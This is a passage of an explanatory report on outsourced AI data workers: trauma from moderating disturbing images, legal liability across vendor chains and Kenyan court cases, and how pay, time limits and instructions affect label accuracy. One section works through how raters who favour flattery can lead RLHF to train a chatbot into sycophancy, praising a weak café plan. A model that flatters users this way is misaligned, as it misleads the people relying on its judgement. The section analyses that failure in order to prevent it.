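Lewitzka and colleagues designed two experiments to avoid this problem and published their plans before collecting the data. They recruited American online workers, taught them a set of rules based on Facebook's and had them judge 32 images, 24 of which showed disturbing subjects such as dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

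In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to view ordinary, greyscale or blurred images. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. Under standard statistical assumptions, these results were roughly 17 to 25 times as likely if the format made no difference as if it did.

The results for intrusive memories were less precise. People who saw blurred images had about 42% more intrusive memories than people who saw ordinary images, but the margin of error runs from 6% fewer to 112% more. For greyscale images, the margin runs from 25% fewer to 69% more. These differences could easily be due to chance, but a large benefit from blurring looks unlikely.

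One possible explanation is that people fill in what they can't see. Participants who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. The experiment didn't test whether this kept the images in their minds.

The second experiment let 365 people choose a format, as Facebook's moderators can. Most (70%) chose ordinary images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. Again, mood, anxiety and the number of intrusive memories didn't differ significantly between people who chose altered images and people who didn't. Of the measures of how bad the memories were, only distress differed, and it was higher among people who chose altered images.

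This second result is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because people who asked for blur or greyscale may have been more easily upset to begin with. The altered images could then have helped them and still left them no better off than everyone else. The first experiment also found no benefit, and this explanation doesn't apply to it because participants were assigned at random.

About two-thirds of the people who chose greyscale nevertheless said it reduced the images' impact, as did half of those who chose blur. A company that asked its moderators whether the tool helped would probably have concluded that it did.

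#### How far the simulations apply

Judging 32 images in one sitting is very different from judging hundreds a day for years, and only about 6% of the participants had any moderation experience. Greyscale might help with tiredness that builds up over a week, which a half-hour session can't show. However, neither the simulations nor the Google trial found that greyscale or blur reduced negative feelings, so they conflict less than they seem to. Their results differ on positive mood, which is the Google finding that expectations could most easily have affected.

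Blur that people can adjust for each image may work better than a fixed setting. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which mock moderators who could adjust the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings than people who saw unblurred images. They suggest that the sense of control may matter more than the blur.

The simulations suggest that moderate blur reduces accuracy only slightly on obvious cases. Participants in every group flagged more than 13 of 14 clear violations on average. But the researchers had excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14, which makes the groups look more alike.

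Other ways of altering the material have had mixed results. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* tested six techniques for video moderators and found that making the footage look like a cartoon and inserting pleasant videos between the unpleasant ones both significantly reduced negative emotions.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a text moderation tool that hides the target of an insult behind a grey box and rewrites offensive phrases more mildly. Moderators can click to see the original. In a simulation with 80 people, those who used the tool were no less tired or upset than those who read the original comments, though in interviews they described it as a useful buffer. Each of the four groups had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

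The tool didn't make people less accurate at deciding whether a comment was hate speech, but they rated the softened comments as less severe. That would be a problem for a developer who needs annotators to rate how hateful the original comments are.

### Exposure limits, rotation and breaks

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting moderators' daily exposure to distressing content, but they didn't test a limit, and their results only weakly support one. Among the moderators in their international survey who had experienced trauma, each extra hour of distressing content a day was associated with a score 0.6 points higher on the PTSD questionnaire, with a margin of error from 0.6 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The cut-off for probable PTSD is 27.5 points.

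That estimate may be too low because the calculation also adjusted for how often moderators had intrusive memories of their work and how distressing those memories were. If longer hours cause PTSD symptoms partly by causing such memories, the adjustment would leave some of the harm out of the estimate. The estimate therefore gives employers little reason to abandon limits on hours.

A limit in hours is also a poor measure of how much a person sees. Spence and DeMarco note that moderators often decide in 10 to 30 seconds, so a moderator could see anywhere from 240 to 720 images in two hours. If the employer raises the quota when it cuts the hours, the moderator may see as much as before.

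Rotation moves people between disturbing and milder work without reducing the total amount of exposure, so whether it helps depends on how harm builds up. For example, ten people could label violent videos every day, or 50 people could each do it one day a week. Spence and DeMarco found more distress among people with daily exposure but little difference between weekly and rarer exposure, which favours spreading the work across 50 people. But if a single video can make a vulnerable person ill, rotation puts five times as many people at risk. Neither their survey nor Gauthier and colleagues' research tested rotation directly.

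Companies can avoid this dilemma by reducing reviewers' total exposure to graphic material. Vendors often have several people label the same item to check the result, which multiplies exposure. For the most graphic material, they could ask for one human label and add others only where that label disagrees with a model's. Using AI raters instead would reduce exposure further, though they have the weaknesses described earlier.

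Even pleasant breaks may not help reviewers much on their own. In *Awe versus aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented posts, and showed them pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures had little effect. The longer people had worked as moderators, the worse they felt during the task, which the researchers took as a sign that negative emotions accumulate. The positive clips that helped video moderators may have worked better because those moderators were newer to the work, or because the material was different.

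### Resilience training

TaskUs gives its moderators regular training sessions during paid hours, with role plays, games, music and exercises for handling stress. Savio and colleagues surveyed 311 moderators who took part, first within three months of joining, then after 5 to 10 months, and then after 11 to 16 months. Only 131 took the third survey, and the table shows how they changed. Compassion satisfaction is the pleasure people take in helping others through their work.

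| Measure (possible scores) | First survey | Third survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 21.2 | Not significant |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 18.0 | Small rise |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 34.9 | Small fall |
| Compassion satisfaction (10–50) | 45.2 | 43.6 | Small fall |

The paper's abstract lists burnout among the measures that declined, but burnout scores rose, so burnout got worse. For the change in secondary traumatic stress, the margin of error works out at between a fall of 0.7 points and a rise of 2.7, so a large average increase among these 131 people is unlikely.

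Savio and colleagues see this stability as a sign that the training may protect people. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell whether the moderators' stress would have stayed level even if they hadn't been trained. TaskUs screens applicants, so it may have hired people who cope well, and serious symptoms may take longer than 16 months to develop.

The published averages also offer some support for the suspicion that people who were doing badly dropped out. At the second survey, the 180 people who never took a third survey averaged about 19.4 on burnout, compared with 17.7 for the 131 who did. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but joining late wouldn't obviously make them more burnt out.

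All the researchers worked for TaskUs, which sells moderation services and benefits if its training looks effective. They had no part in delivering the training, and they published results that don't reflect well on it. But the study relied on moderators describing their mental health to their employer, and some may have played down their symptoms despite a promise of confidentiality.

Savio and colleagues argue that a control group would have been unethical because it would have meant withholding protection from people at risk. This assumes that the training works, which is what the trial would test. The company could also run a fair comparison without leaving anyone unprotected. It could randomly assign people to the current programme or a different one, as the researchers suggest, or vary how much training each group gets. An outside team could run the survey and follow up with people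 who leave.

### Counselling and talking about the work

Counselling mainly helps people who are already distressed, so it can't replace measures that prevent harm. The surveys of moderators don't show conclusively how well it works, and many freelancers can't get it. One task designer in *Locating Risk* gave workers a helpline number, but few other designers described any support after a task.

Advice for moderators doesn't always suit other reviewers. Pendse and colleagues describe a common approach in which moderators keep an emotional distance from disturbing content at work but try to stay sensitive to others' suffering in daily life. That approach could be hard for a red teamer who has to think like an abuser to write a convincing prompt.

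Letting reviewers talk about their work may be a cheaper form of help. In the international survey by Gauthier and colleagues, moderators who had told more people about some aspect of their job had fewer symptoms of depression, and those with past trauma also had fewer symptoms of PTSD. Perhaps talking helped them, or perhaps people who feel worse withdraw from their friends. A confidentiality agreement can protect users by barring reviewers from sharing private chats and footage, and still let a reviewer tell her husband or her doctor that she spent the day reading about child abuse and can't sleep.

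## Who is legally responsible for outsourced reviewers

Companies have more reason to pay for warnings, exposure limits and counselling if they would otherwise have to compensate reviewers who become ill from the work. A company's liability depends largely on whether it owes the reviewer a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing someone foreseeable harm. To win damages for negligence, a reviewer generally has to show that the company owed her this duty and that its failure to take reasonable steps made her ill.

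Employers almost everywhere owe such a duty to their employees. Outsourcing complicates this because the company that chose the disturbing material often doesn't employ the person who has to read it, and sometimes that person has no employer at all.

### How companies pass a claim along the chain

Suppose an American AI company wants 50,000 prompts about child abuse and suicide to test its chatbot. It hires a vendor in San Francisco that runs a freelance platform, and the vendor pays a subcontractor in Nairobi to recruit people. Amina, who lives in Nakuru, Kenya, accepts the vendor's online terms and writes prompts at home for four months. She starts having nightmares, and a psychiatrist diagnoses her with PTSD.

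The AI company can reply that the vendor agreed to look after the workers. The vendor can reply that Amina is self-employed and that the AI company wrote the instructions. The subcontractor only recruited her and never saw a prompt. All of them can add that she chose the task and could have stopped. OpenAI made the AI company's argument when it said that its vendor, Sama, was responsible for the pay and mental health support of the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI.

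Each reply may be accurate. The client chose the subject, the quantity and the deadline, while the vendor decided how many prompts Amina could take on. If she also worked for two other platforms, none of the three would know her total exposure. A two-hour daily limit on each platform would allow her six hours a day.

The companies' contracts can settle which of them ultimately pays, but they normally can't take away any claim Amina has against them.

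### Whether anyone employed her

Amina's terms call her an independent contractor. Courts in many countries look at how the work is done, whatever the contract calls the worker. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that she works free of its control, does work outside its usual business and runs a business of her own. A vendor that sells training data would struggle to show that writing it is outside its usual business. An EU directive on platform work also contains a presumption of employment.

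In California, reviewers who are employees have rights that contractors lack, including the minimum wage, overtime and paid expenses, according to *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which represents such workers. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a Californian freelancer, sued Scale AI in a state court for misclassifying and underpaying its workers. He also complained of too little time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). Scale AI disputed the claims, and the two sides settled for $12.5 million after mediation, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by the law firm King & Siegel. The settlement did not resolve whether the workers were employees.

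Employee status can also hinder a claim for illness. American employees usually have to rely on workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays without proof of fault but generally stops them from suing their employer for negligence. California's scheme usually covers psychiatric injury only after six months in the job. A Californian who did Amina's work for four months and proved she was an employee might therefore win the minimum wage but get nothing for her PTSD.

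California's employment rules wouldn't normally cover Amina, who works in Kenya. But a Kenyan judge has gone further than the American courts did in these disputes. Although Sama had hired the former Facebook moderators who brought the case, the judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts with Facebook's own software (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). This was an early ruling, and the trial could still end differently. The same reasoning might help Amina less against the AI company, because she worked on the vendor's software.

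### Responsibility without an employment contract

A company can owe a duty of care to someone it doesn't employ. Under California law, a business that hires a contractor usually isn't liable when the contractor's workers get hurt, but it can be if it kept control over part of the work and used that control in a way that contributed to the injury.

The largest known payment to moderators came from a client that used outsourced moderators. In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts as an employee of a staffing vendor, sued Facebook for failing to protect her and her colleagues from psychological harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million in a settlement covering about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states. Each would get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000. The average was about $4,600 before legal fees, which wouldn't pay for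 long treatment in the United States.

Facebook also agreed that its American vendors would give moderators access to regular counselling, and that its review tools would mute videos by default. It admitted no wrongdoing, and a settlement doesn't bind other courts. But the terms make it harder for a client to argue it has no influence over conditions at its vendors.

Basing liability on control can put clients that protect reviewers at a legal disadvantage. If a client requires counselling and daily limits, an injured worker can use those requirements as evidence that it controlled the work. A client that specifies only the number of prompts and the deadline can argue that it left working conditions to the vendor. Courts could avoid rewarding this hands-off approach by asking who could reasonably have prevented the harm, since a client that sets the subject and the deadline could usually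 have done something to prevent it.

The American case closest to Amina's is *Schuster v. Scale AI*, which freelancers on the Outlier platform filed in a federal court in California in January 2025. They say they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards, and that some developed PTSD. They asked for damages and a programme to monitor their health. Because they sued the vendor, even a complete victory might establish little about the legal responsibility of the AI companies that wanted the prompts.

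In *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability* (Workforce Bulletin), employment lawyers treated the case as a test of whether training data can itself make a workplace unsafe. The court was still considering the claims when they wrote, and no ruling on liability for the psychological harm appears to have followed. The $12.5 million settlement in McKinney's case resolved wage claims, so it shouldn't be read as compensation for trauma.

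### Which country's courts will hear the case

Amina would probably prefer to sue in Kenya, where she can attend hearings and find a lawyer she can afford. But the vendor's terms may send disputes to a court or a private arbitrator in California, and neither American company has an office in Kenya.

Meta has made similar arguments in Kenya since May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Meta argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. Motaung's lawyers pointed out that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue in the country. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. Meta then denied that it did business in Kenya, and almost a year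 passed before the judge let Motaung serve court papers on it abroad.

The second suit began in March 2023, after Meta stopped using Sama for moderation, and eventually involved about 185 moderators. The EastAfrican's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024) reports their claims that they lost their jobs for organising a union and were then blacklisted at Majorel, the vendor that took over. In June 2023 the court ordered that Sama keep paying them and that they receive medical and psychological care while the case continued. Mediation that autumn failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

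On 20 September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled against Meta, which had argued that the labour court had no power over a foreign corporation because Kenya's constitution doesn't apply outside the country. The judges held that the labour court was right to step in when the moderators faced dismissal, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The ruling allowed both cases to go to trial but did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. No trial court has yet tested the psychiatrist's diagnoses of severe PTSD.

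Nothias still described both suits as ongoing in 2026. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that in November more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability for their working conditions. No final judgment has been reported, more than four years after Motaung sued. News reports of the appeal said the moderators wanted $1.6 billion, but Nothias links that figure to a different case, in which Ethiopians accuse Facebook of spreading hatred during the Tigray war.

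The Ethiopians' case also matters for reviewers. Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts, but the High Court refused to dismiss the case. It held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook's content was being reviewed in Nairobi when the petition was filed, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for a dispute over new evidence.

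Amina could argue that the subcontractor's office in Nairobi gives Kenyan courts the same connection to her case. If the vendor had recruited her directly over the internet, she could not make that argument. A client worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer freelancers to office employees, even though office employees at least have colleagues and a counsellor on site. Even without an office, Gakeri's reasoning would still help Amina if the AI company sells its chatbot in Kenya.

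If Amina won in Nairobi but the companies had no assets in Kenya and refused to pay, she would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

### Whether she accepted the risk

Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop at any time. These measures could defeat a worker's legal claim if the worker understood the danger and could actually stop without a penalty.

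Courts in the English tradition, which Kenya inherited, have long been wary of this argument. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a railway worker knew that a crane was swinging stones over his head and kept working. The House of Lords held that knowing about the danger and staying did not mean he had agreed to bear the risk of his employer's negligence. He was an employee, so Amina's case would be stronger if she could show that she was one too, or that she had as little practical choice as he did.

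Written warnings can also help the worker, because a company that issued one can hardly claim that nobody foresaw the illness it described. In 2020 The Verge reported that the vendor Accenture had asked YouTube moderators to sign a statement acknowledging that the job could cause PTSD. The waiver that xAI gave its staff creates the same problem for xAI. Neither the Facebook settlement nor the Kenyan jurisdiction rulings decided how much legal weight these acknowledgements carry.

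### Support and the cause of the illness

Companies also say they provided help. Meta told The Guardian in 2024 that its contracts with vendors set out detailed expectations for counselling, training and access to private healthcare. Proof that moderators could use good counselling would support a defence that Meta took reasonable steps. A contract term is much weaker evidence, because workers may be unable to use the counselling it requires. Sama's text annotators, for example, said their workload meant they could rarely get to sessions. The Kenyan court's order for medical care suggests that it wasn't willing to leave that care to the companies until trial, though it didn't decide whether the earlier support had been adequate.

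Amina would still have to prove that the prompts made her ill, and the companies could point to any earlier trauma. A Spanish moderator who had reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts in Barcelona for a Meta vendor owned by Telus proved such a link in January 2024. The social security authorities had treated his psychiatric illness as an ordinary one, but a Barcelona labour court ruled that it was a work accident and that his job was its only cause.

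This classification brings higher sick pay in Spain and doesn't require proof that the employer was careless. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether Meta owed him a duty of care or whether his counselling was good enough. An ill worker can get money more easily through such a system than through a negligence suit, but a freelancer without work-injury insurance may get nothing. The system also puts less pressure on the client, unless the vendor raises its prices to cover the cost.

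### Kenya's outsourcing bill

Kenya's parliament has been considering *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), which would add a section making outsourcing companies responsible for any claim that an employee raises about the contract of service. The companies couldn't argue in their defence that somebody else benefited from the work. Mzalendo, a site that monitors parliament, has a copy of the text.

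TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presented the bill as a burden on vendors, while Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* reported workers' fears that it would protect the vendors' clients. Both could be right, because a court may conclude that workers can bring claims only against the vendor. In *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, an investigation for the African newspaper The Continent published in Italian, Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) concluded that the bill would in effect free clients such as Meta from liability.

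The bill has no clause barring claims against a client, so reading it as a ban on them is probably too strong. It defines an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service. Kenya's existing law uses much the same words, and a judge still called Meta the true employer. A claim that a client was negligent, or violated a constitutional right, arguably isn't about the contract of service. But the bill would give Meta's lawyers a better argument than they have now, and President William Ruto seems to want it to end such cases. In December 2024 he told Sama's representatives that the law had changed and nobody could take them to court again.

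He was wrong on both counts. The Senate didn't give the bill its first reading until March 2025, and the bill would make Sama easier to sue. A different act with the same title became law that December, according to the Kenyan National Assembly's *Bills Tracker, 2026* (2026), and this has probably added to the confusion.

The Senate passed the outsourcing bill in August 2025. A group of 36 digital workers challenged it, arguing that the Senate hadn't consulted the public properly, but the High Court dismissed the case in June 2026 because the bill wasn't yet law (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). Otieno and her co-writers reported that parliament approved amendments in August 2026. The president must also sign the bill, and there has been no report that he has.

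The bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, defends it as a way to attract investors while respecting Kenyan labour law. Clear rules about vendors would help office workers, who would no longer have to prove that Sama was more than a go-between. But a vendor may have too little money to pay a large award, especially after losing its main client. Sama cut more than 1,100 jobs within weeks of losing Meta's work in 2026. Holding both the client and the vendor liable, and letting them divide the payment between themselves, would protect workers better. It might also lead some clients to move the work to another country, which would hurt workers where jobs are scarce.

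It is less clear whether freelancers such as Amina would gain. The bill would count people who work remotely within an outsourcing arrangement as employees, which could include her. But it would make vendors responsible only for claims about a contract of service, and a platform would probably deny that it had given her one. Wycliffe Alutalala, chair of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, told a radio interviewer that the bill should expressly reclassify workers hired online as employees, Kipruto reported.

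### Voluntary standards

Clients can use published guidance to work out what reasonable care involves before a court rules on it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition whose founders include Google, Microsoft and Facebook, published guidance in 2021 for companies that buy labelling. The guidance recommends paying at least a local living wage, testing a task before launching it, writing clear instructions and giving workers a way to raise problems. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores labour platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation.

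There is little evidence that buyers follow these standards. Google DeepMind worked with the Partnership to apply its guidance to the company's own research, and the two published an account of this in 2022. The account shows that a large developer can use the guidance, but it isn't an independent audit because the company helped write it. OpenAI also belonged to the Partnership, yet some of the Kenyans who labelled explicit text for the company took home $1.32 an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a living wage.

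Membership doesn't oblige a company to let anyone inspect its vendors, and a bad Fairwork score carries no fine. Buyers could enforce the standards by refusing to hire vendors that fail them, but AI companies often don't name their vendors, so outsiders can't easily check whether any buyers do this.

The guidance could matter more in court. Judges often treat an industry's published standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even when those standards are voluntary. If Amina's client belonged to the Partnership and gave her no way to report that the prompts were making her ill, her lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence that the client failed to take reasonable care.

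## How pay, time limits and instructions affect the accuracy of labels

Poor working conditions can also affect people who use the finished model, if reviewers produce worse labels as a result. A reviewer who gets five minutes for a task that needs fifteen will probably make more mistakes. The damage depends on the kind of mistake, because only some kinds cancel out over thousands of ratings.

### Mistakes, bias and honest disagreement

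People use "bad data" for three different problems. A random error is a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, that is equally likely to favour either answer. A systematic error pushes labels in one direction, for example when raters reward long answers because they look thorough. Honest disagreement occurs when careful raters want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy.

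Adding raters helps with random slips, which tend to cancel out, but does little about a systematic error that the new raters share. Where people honestly disagree, there is no correct answer, but more raters give a better estimate of how opinion divides. If opinion splits 60 to 40, a developer who simply follows the majority may train a chatbot that annoys 40% of its users.

#### Measuring agreement

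The simplest way to compare two people's labels is to count how often they agree. Suppose two annotators each sort 100 comments into hateful and harmless. Both call the same five comments hateful and the same 85 harmless. Of the other ten, each annotator calls a different five hateful. They agree on 90% of the comments, which seems high.

But each of them called only ten comments hateful. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time by luck (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

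kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This describes their work better than the 90% agreement does, because they agreed on only five of the 15 comments that at least one of them called hateful. If each had called half the comments hateful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so comparing kappas between datasets with different mixes of material can be misleading.

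Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, not whether their labels are accurate. Two annotators who both mistake sarcastic praise for sincere praise will agree perfectly. A low kappa can also come from honest disagreement. A vendor that drops people who often disagree with their colleagues may lose the only annotator who recognises a local slur.

### How errors reach the reward model

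Most reward models rest on a formula that turns the scores of two answers, a and b, into the probability that a rater prefers a:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores, or rewards, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If a scores 1.39 points more than b, the probability is 0.80. Training starts with the choices raters made and finds scores that fit them.

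#### Random flips

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer a clear explanation of how to descale a kettle to a muddled one, but raters are in a hurry and record the opposite of what they meant 20% of the time. The clear answer is then preferred in 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68% of the recorded comparisons. The estimated gap in reward between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so training favours clarity less strongly. The clear answer still scores higher as long as raters record the opposite of what they meant less than 50% of the time.

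The main effect of the flips is that the developer would need roughly three to four times as many ratings to be equally sure which answer people prefer. If it knows the flip rate, it can also recover the original 0.80 by calculating (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method based on this idea and puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

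*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a much higher rate, about 39%, for HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human comparisons. If all those labels were random flips, a true preference of 0.80 would show up as 0.57. But ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so some of the suspect labels are probably honest judgements that other people wouldn't share. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes the chance of a flip depends on the content and on how the two answers compare, which seems more realistic than one rate for all labels.

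#### A shared taste for flattery

Suppose a user asks whether her plan for a café is any good. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that the rent is higher than her likely income. Among careful raters, 45% prefer the praise. But 15% of all raters always pick the more flattering answer, perhaps because they have no time to check the figures.

The flattering answer now wins 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 53% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this error. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error runs from about 43% to 63%, and a sensible developer would treat the result as inconclusive. With 10,000, it runs from 52% to 54%, and the developer would be confident in the mistaken conclusion that the flattering answer is better.

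In this example, the flattering answer wins once more than about 9% of raters always choose flattery. If only 20% of careful raters had preferred that answer, the 15% who always choose flattery would have raised its share to 32%, and the honest answer would still have won. A bias like this is therefore most likely to change the result when careful raters are closely divided.

An agreement check could easily miss raters who always pick the flattering answer. On pairs like this one, two careful raters agree about 50% of the time, and a careful rater agrees with one who always picks flattery 45% of the time. Test items with known answers would catch these raters sooner, if some of the items include a flattering answer that is clearly worse.

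Training can magnify the error. Developers usually train the chatbot to seek high rewards but penalise it for moving too far from the original model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a standard formula for the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(reward gap / penalty strength). If the penalty strength is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer about the café, it would end up praising the plan about 12% of the time with accurate ratings and about 79% of the time with the biased ones. Real training is messier, but a shift of eight percentage points in the ratings can become a much larger one in what users read.

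The 15% figure is invented, but Sharma and colleagues found this bias in existing preference data, where people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk). According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), some kinds of sycophancy can get stronger after RLHF, though it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the training method or both.

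### Time limits

Google's raters have complained about time limits for years. In *I’m paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results*, Allen (2024) described working with a timer that allowed a few minutes per result, "less time than it takes to do the job right". Many of the results were AI-generated, and Allen had to fact-check them by searching Google. Allen is an officer of the Alphabet Workers Union and wrote the piece to argue for better conditions.

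The Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 69% whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third said they frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason.

The organisers tested the questions on union members, then found respondents through social media and worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high for the workforce as a whole. The percentages are also based on what workers believe about their own accuracy, which nobody checked against their labels.

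The interviews are more useful for understanding how a time limit could lead to errors. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes got paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate other Telus workers reported, taking ten minutes on every video would reduce pay to $7 an hour.

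A rater who watches five minutes of a three-hour video sees less than 3% of it. The rater can easily miss a breach in the rest but is unlikely to imagine one that isn't there, so most mistakes would be missed breaches. Time pressure may therefore cause systematic errors as well as slips, and a second rater with the same five minutes would probably miss the breach too.

A worker on Google projects recalled the person in charge of the company's rating projects telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". It isn't clear whether this person worked for Google or a vendor, but the worker said the aim was to win a project from Google. If vendors compete on speed, a client may get faster but less careful ratings, even if it never asked for less care.

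Without a time limit, clients can't predict what a batch of ratings will cost, but a limit based on the average task will be too short for the hard ones. A former Outlier worker described a five-minute target for tasks that involved reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback. A client could set the limit by the length of the material, or pay for extra time when a rater explains why a task needs it.

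### Work outside the rater's expertise

Google used to tell the GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini's answers to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or maths. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that Google reversed this in December 2024. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

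Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems are working. The point about style and format is reasonable, since someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about a drug is well organised. The note could also help if Google uses it to set aside the rater's view of the facts.

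If Google uses the ratings for measurement, mistakes in them could make a poor medical answer look good in its tests. Confident, well-organised answers may also sway raters who know little about a subject, which would systematically bias the ratings towards answers that sound right.

Non-experts can also mark down a correct answer. A rater in Arkansas, working for a subcontractor of GlobalLogic, told the union that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The rater called this "completely false". Yet a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology rated ginkgo as probably helpful, on limited evidence. The model may have been too confident, but marking its answer as false would also have been a mistake.

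Poor training probably adds to the problem. The union reports that 87% of workers surveyed regularly get tasks they aren't trained for, but this counts everyone who didn't answer "never". About 46% said it happened at least several times a week, and another 37% at least once a month. Those figures are still high, though they come from the same self-selected group.

### What clear instructions can and can't do

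The best experiment on instructions is in Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen's *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023). They asked 307 people, with randomly assigned instructions, to decide whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Another got precise rules, for example that a doorstep could be at most 2 cm high and a ramp must have a handrail. A third got an incomplete version of the rules.

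People with the precise rules got 85.6% of the images right, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the general standard. They took 2.95 seconds per image, slightly longer than the 2.56 seconds with the general standard. More of them also said the instructions had helped a lot.

A few sentences of clear rules made labels much more accurate. If three people with the general standard labelled every image and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. One person with clear rules did slightly better, and the client would pay for one label per image instead of three.

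However, one of the researchers had written the answer key using the same precise rules. Many wheelchair users could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, but anyone who used their own judgement and called it barrier-free would lose a point. Some of the gap therefore reflects how well people could guess a rule they hadn't been shown. Two researchers agreed on all 20 images they both labelled, which suggests that the rules are easy to apply consistently but doesn't show that they are the right rules.

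#### When the client overrules the rater

When a client grades commercial raters' work, raters who disagree with the expected answer have a reason to give the answer they think the client wants instead of their honest opinion. Allen wrote that Google, for example, decides the ratings its raters are graded against. Agreement rates will rise as raters get better at predicting those ratings, whether or not the labels become more accurate.

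Appeals don't always help. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told the union that someone without that expertise had marked down their response. Instead of dealing with an appeal, managers tended to suggest that workers raise their average by doing more good work. That may be quicker for everyone, but the wrong label could still end up in the training data.

Clients have good reason to overrule raters on how concise or formal a chatbot should be. The company is entitled to make that choice, and if each rater applied their own standard, the reward model would learn from inconsistent labels. But a client's instructions can't settle a question of fact, such as whether a café will make money. Clients could have raters follow the rules on style and record any factual objections separately.

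Sometimes an instruction replaces the rater's own judgement. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models through GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by the union that when raters didn't know something, they were told to ask Gemini instead of researching it themselves. A rater who checks a Gemini answer by asking Gemini can miss mistakes that the model repeats, which is also a problem with AI raters. Unlike reviewers who use AI as a shortcut, these raters would be following instructions.

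### Whether higher pay buys better labels

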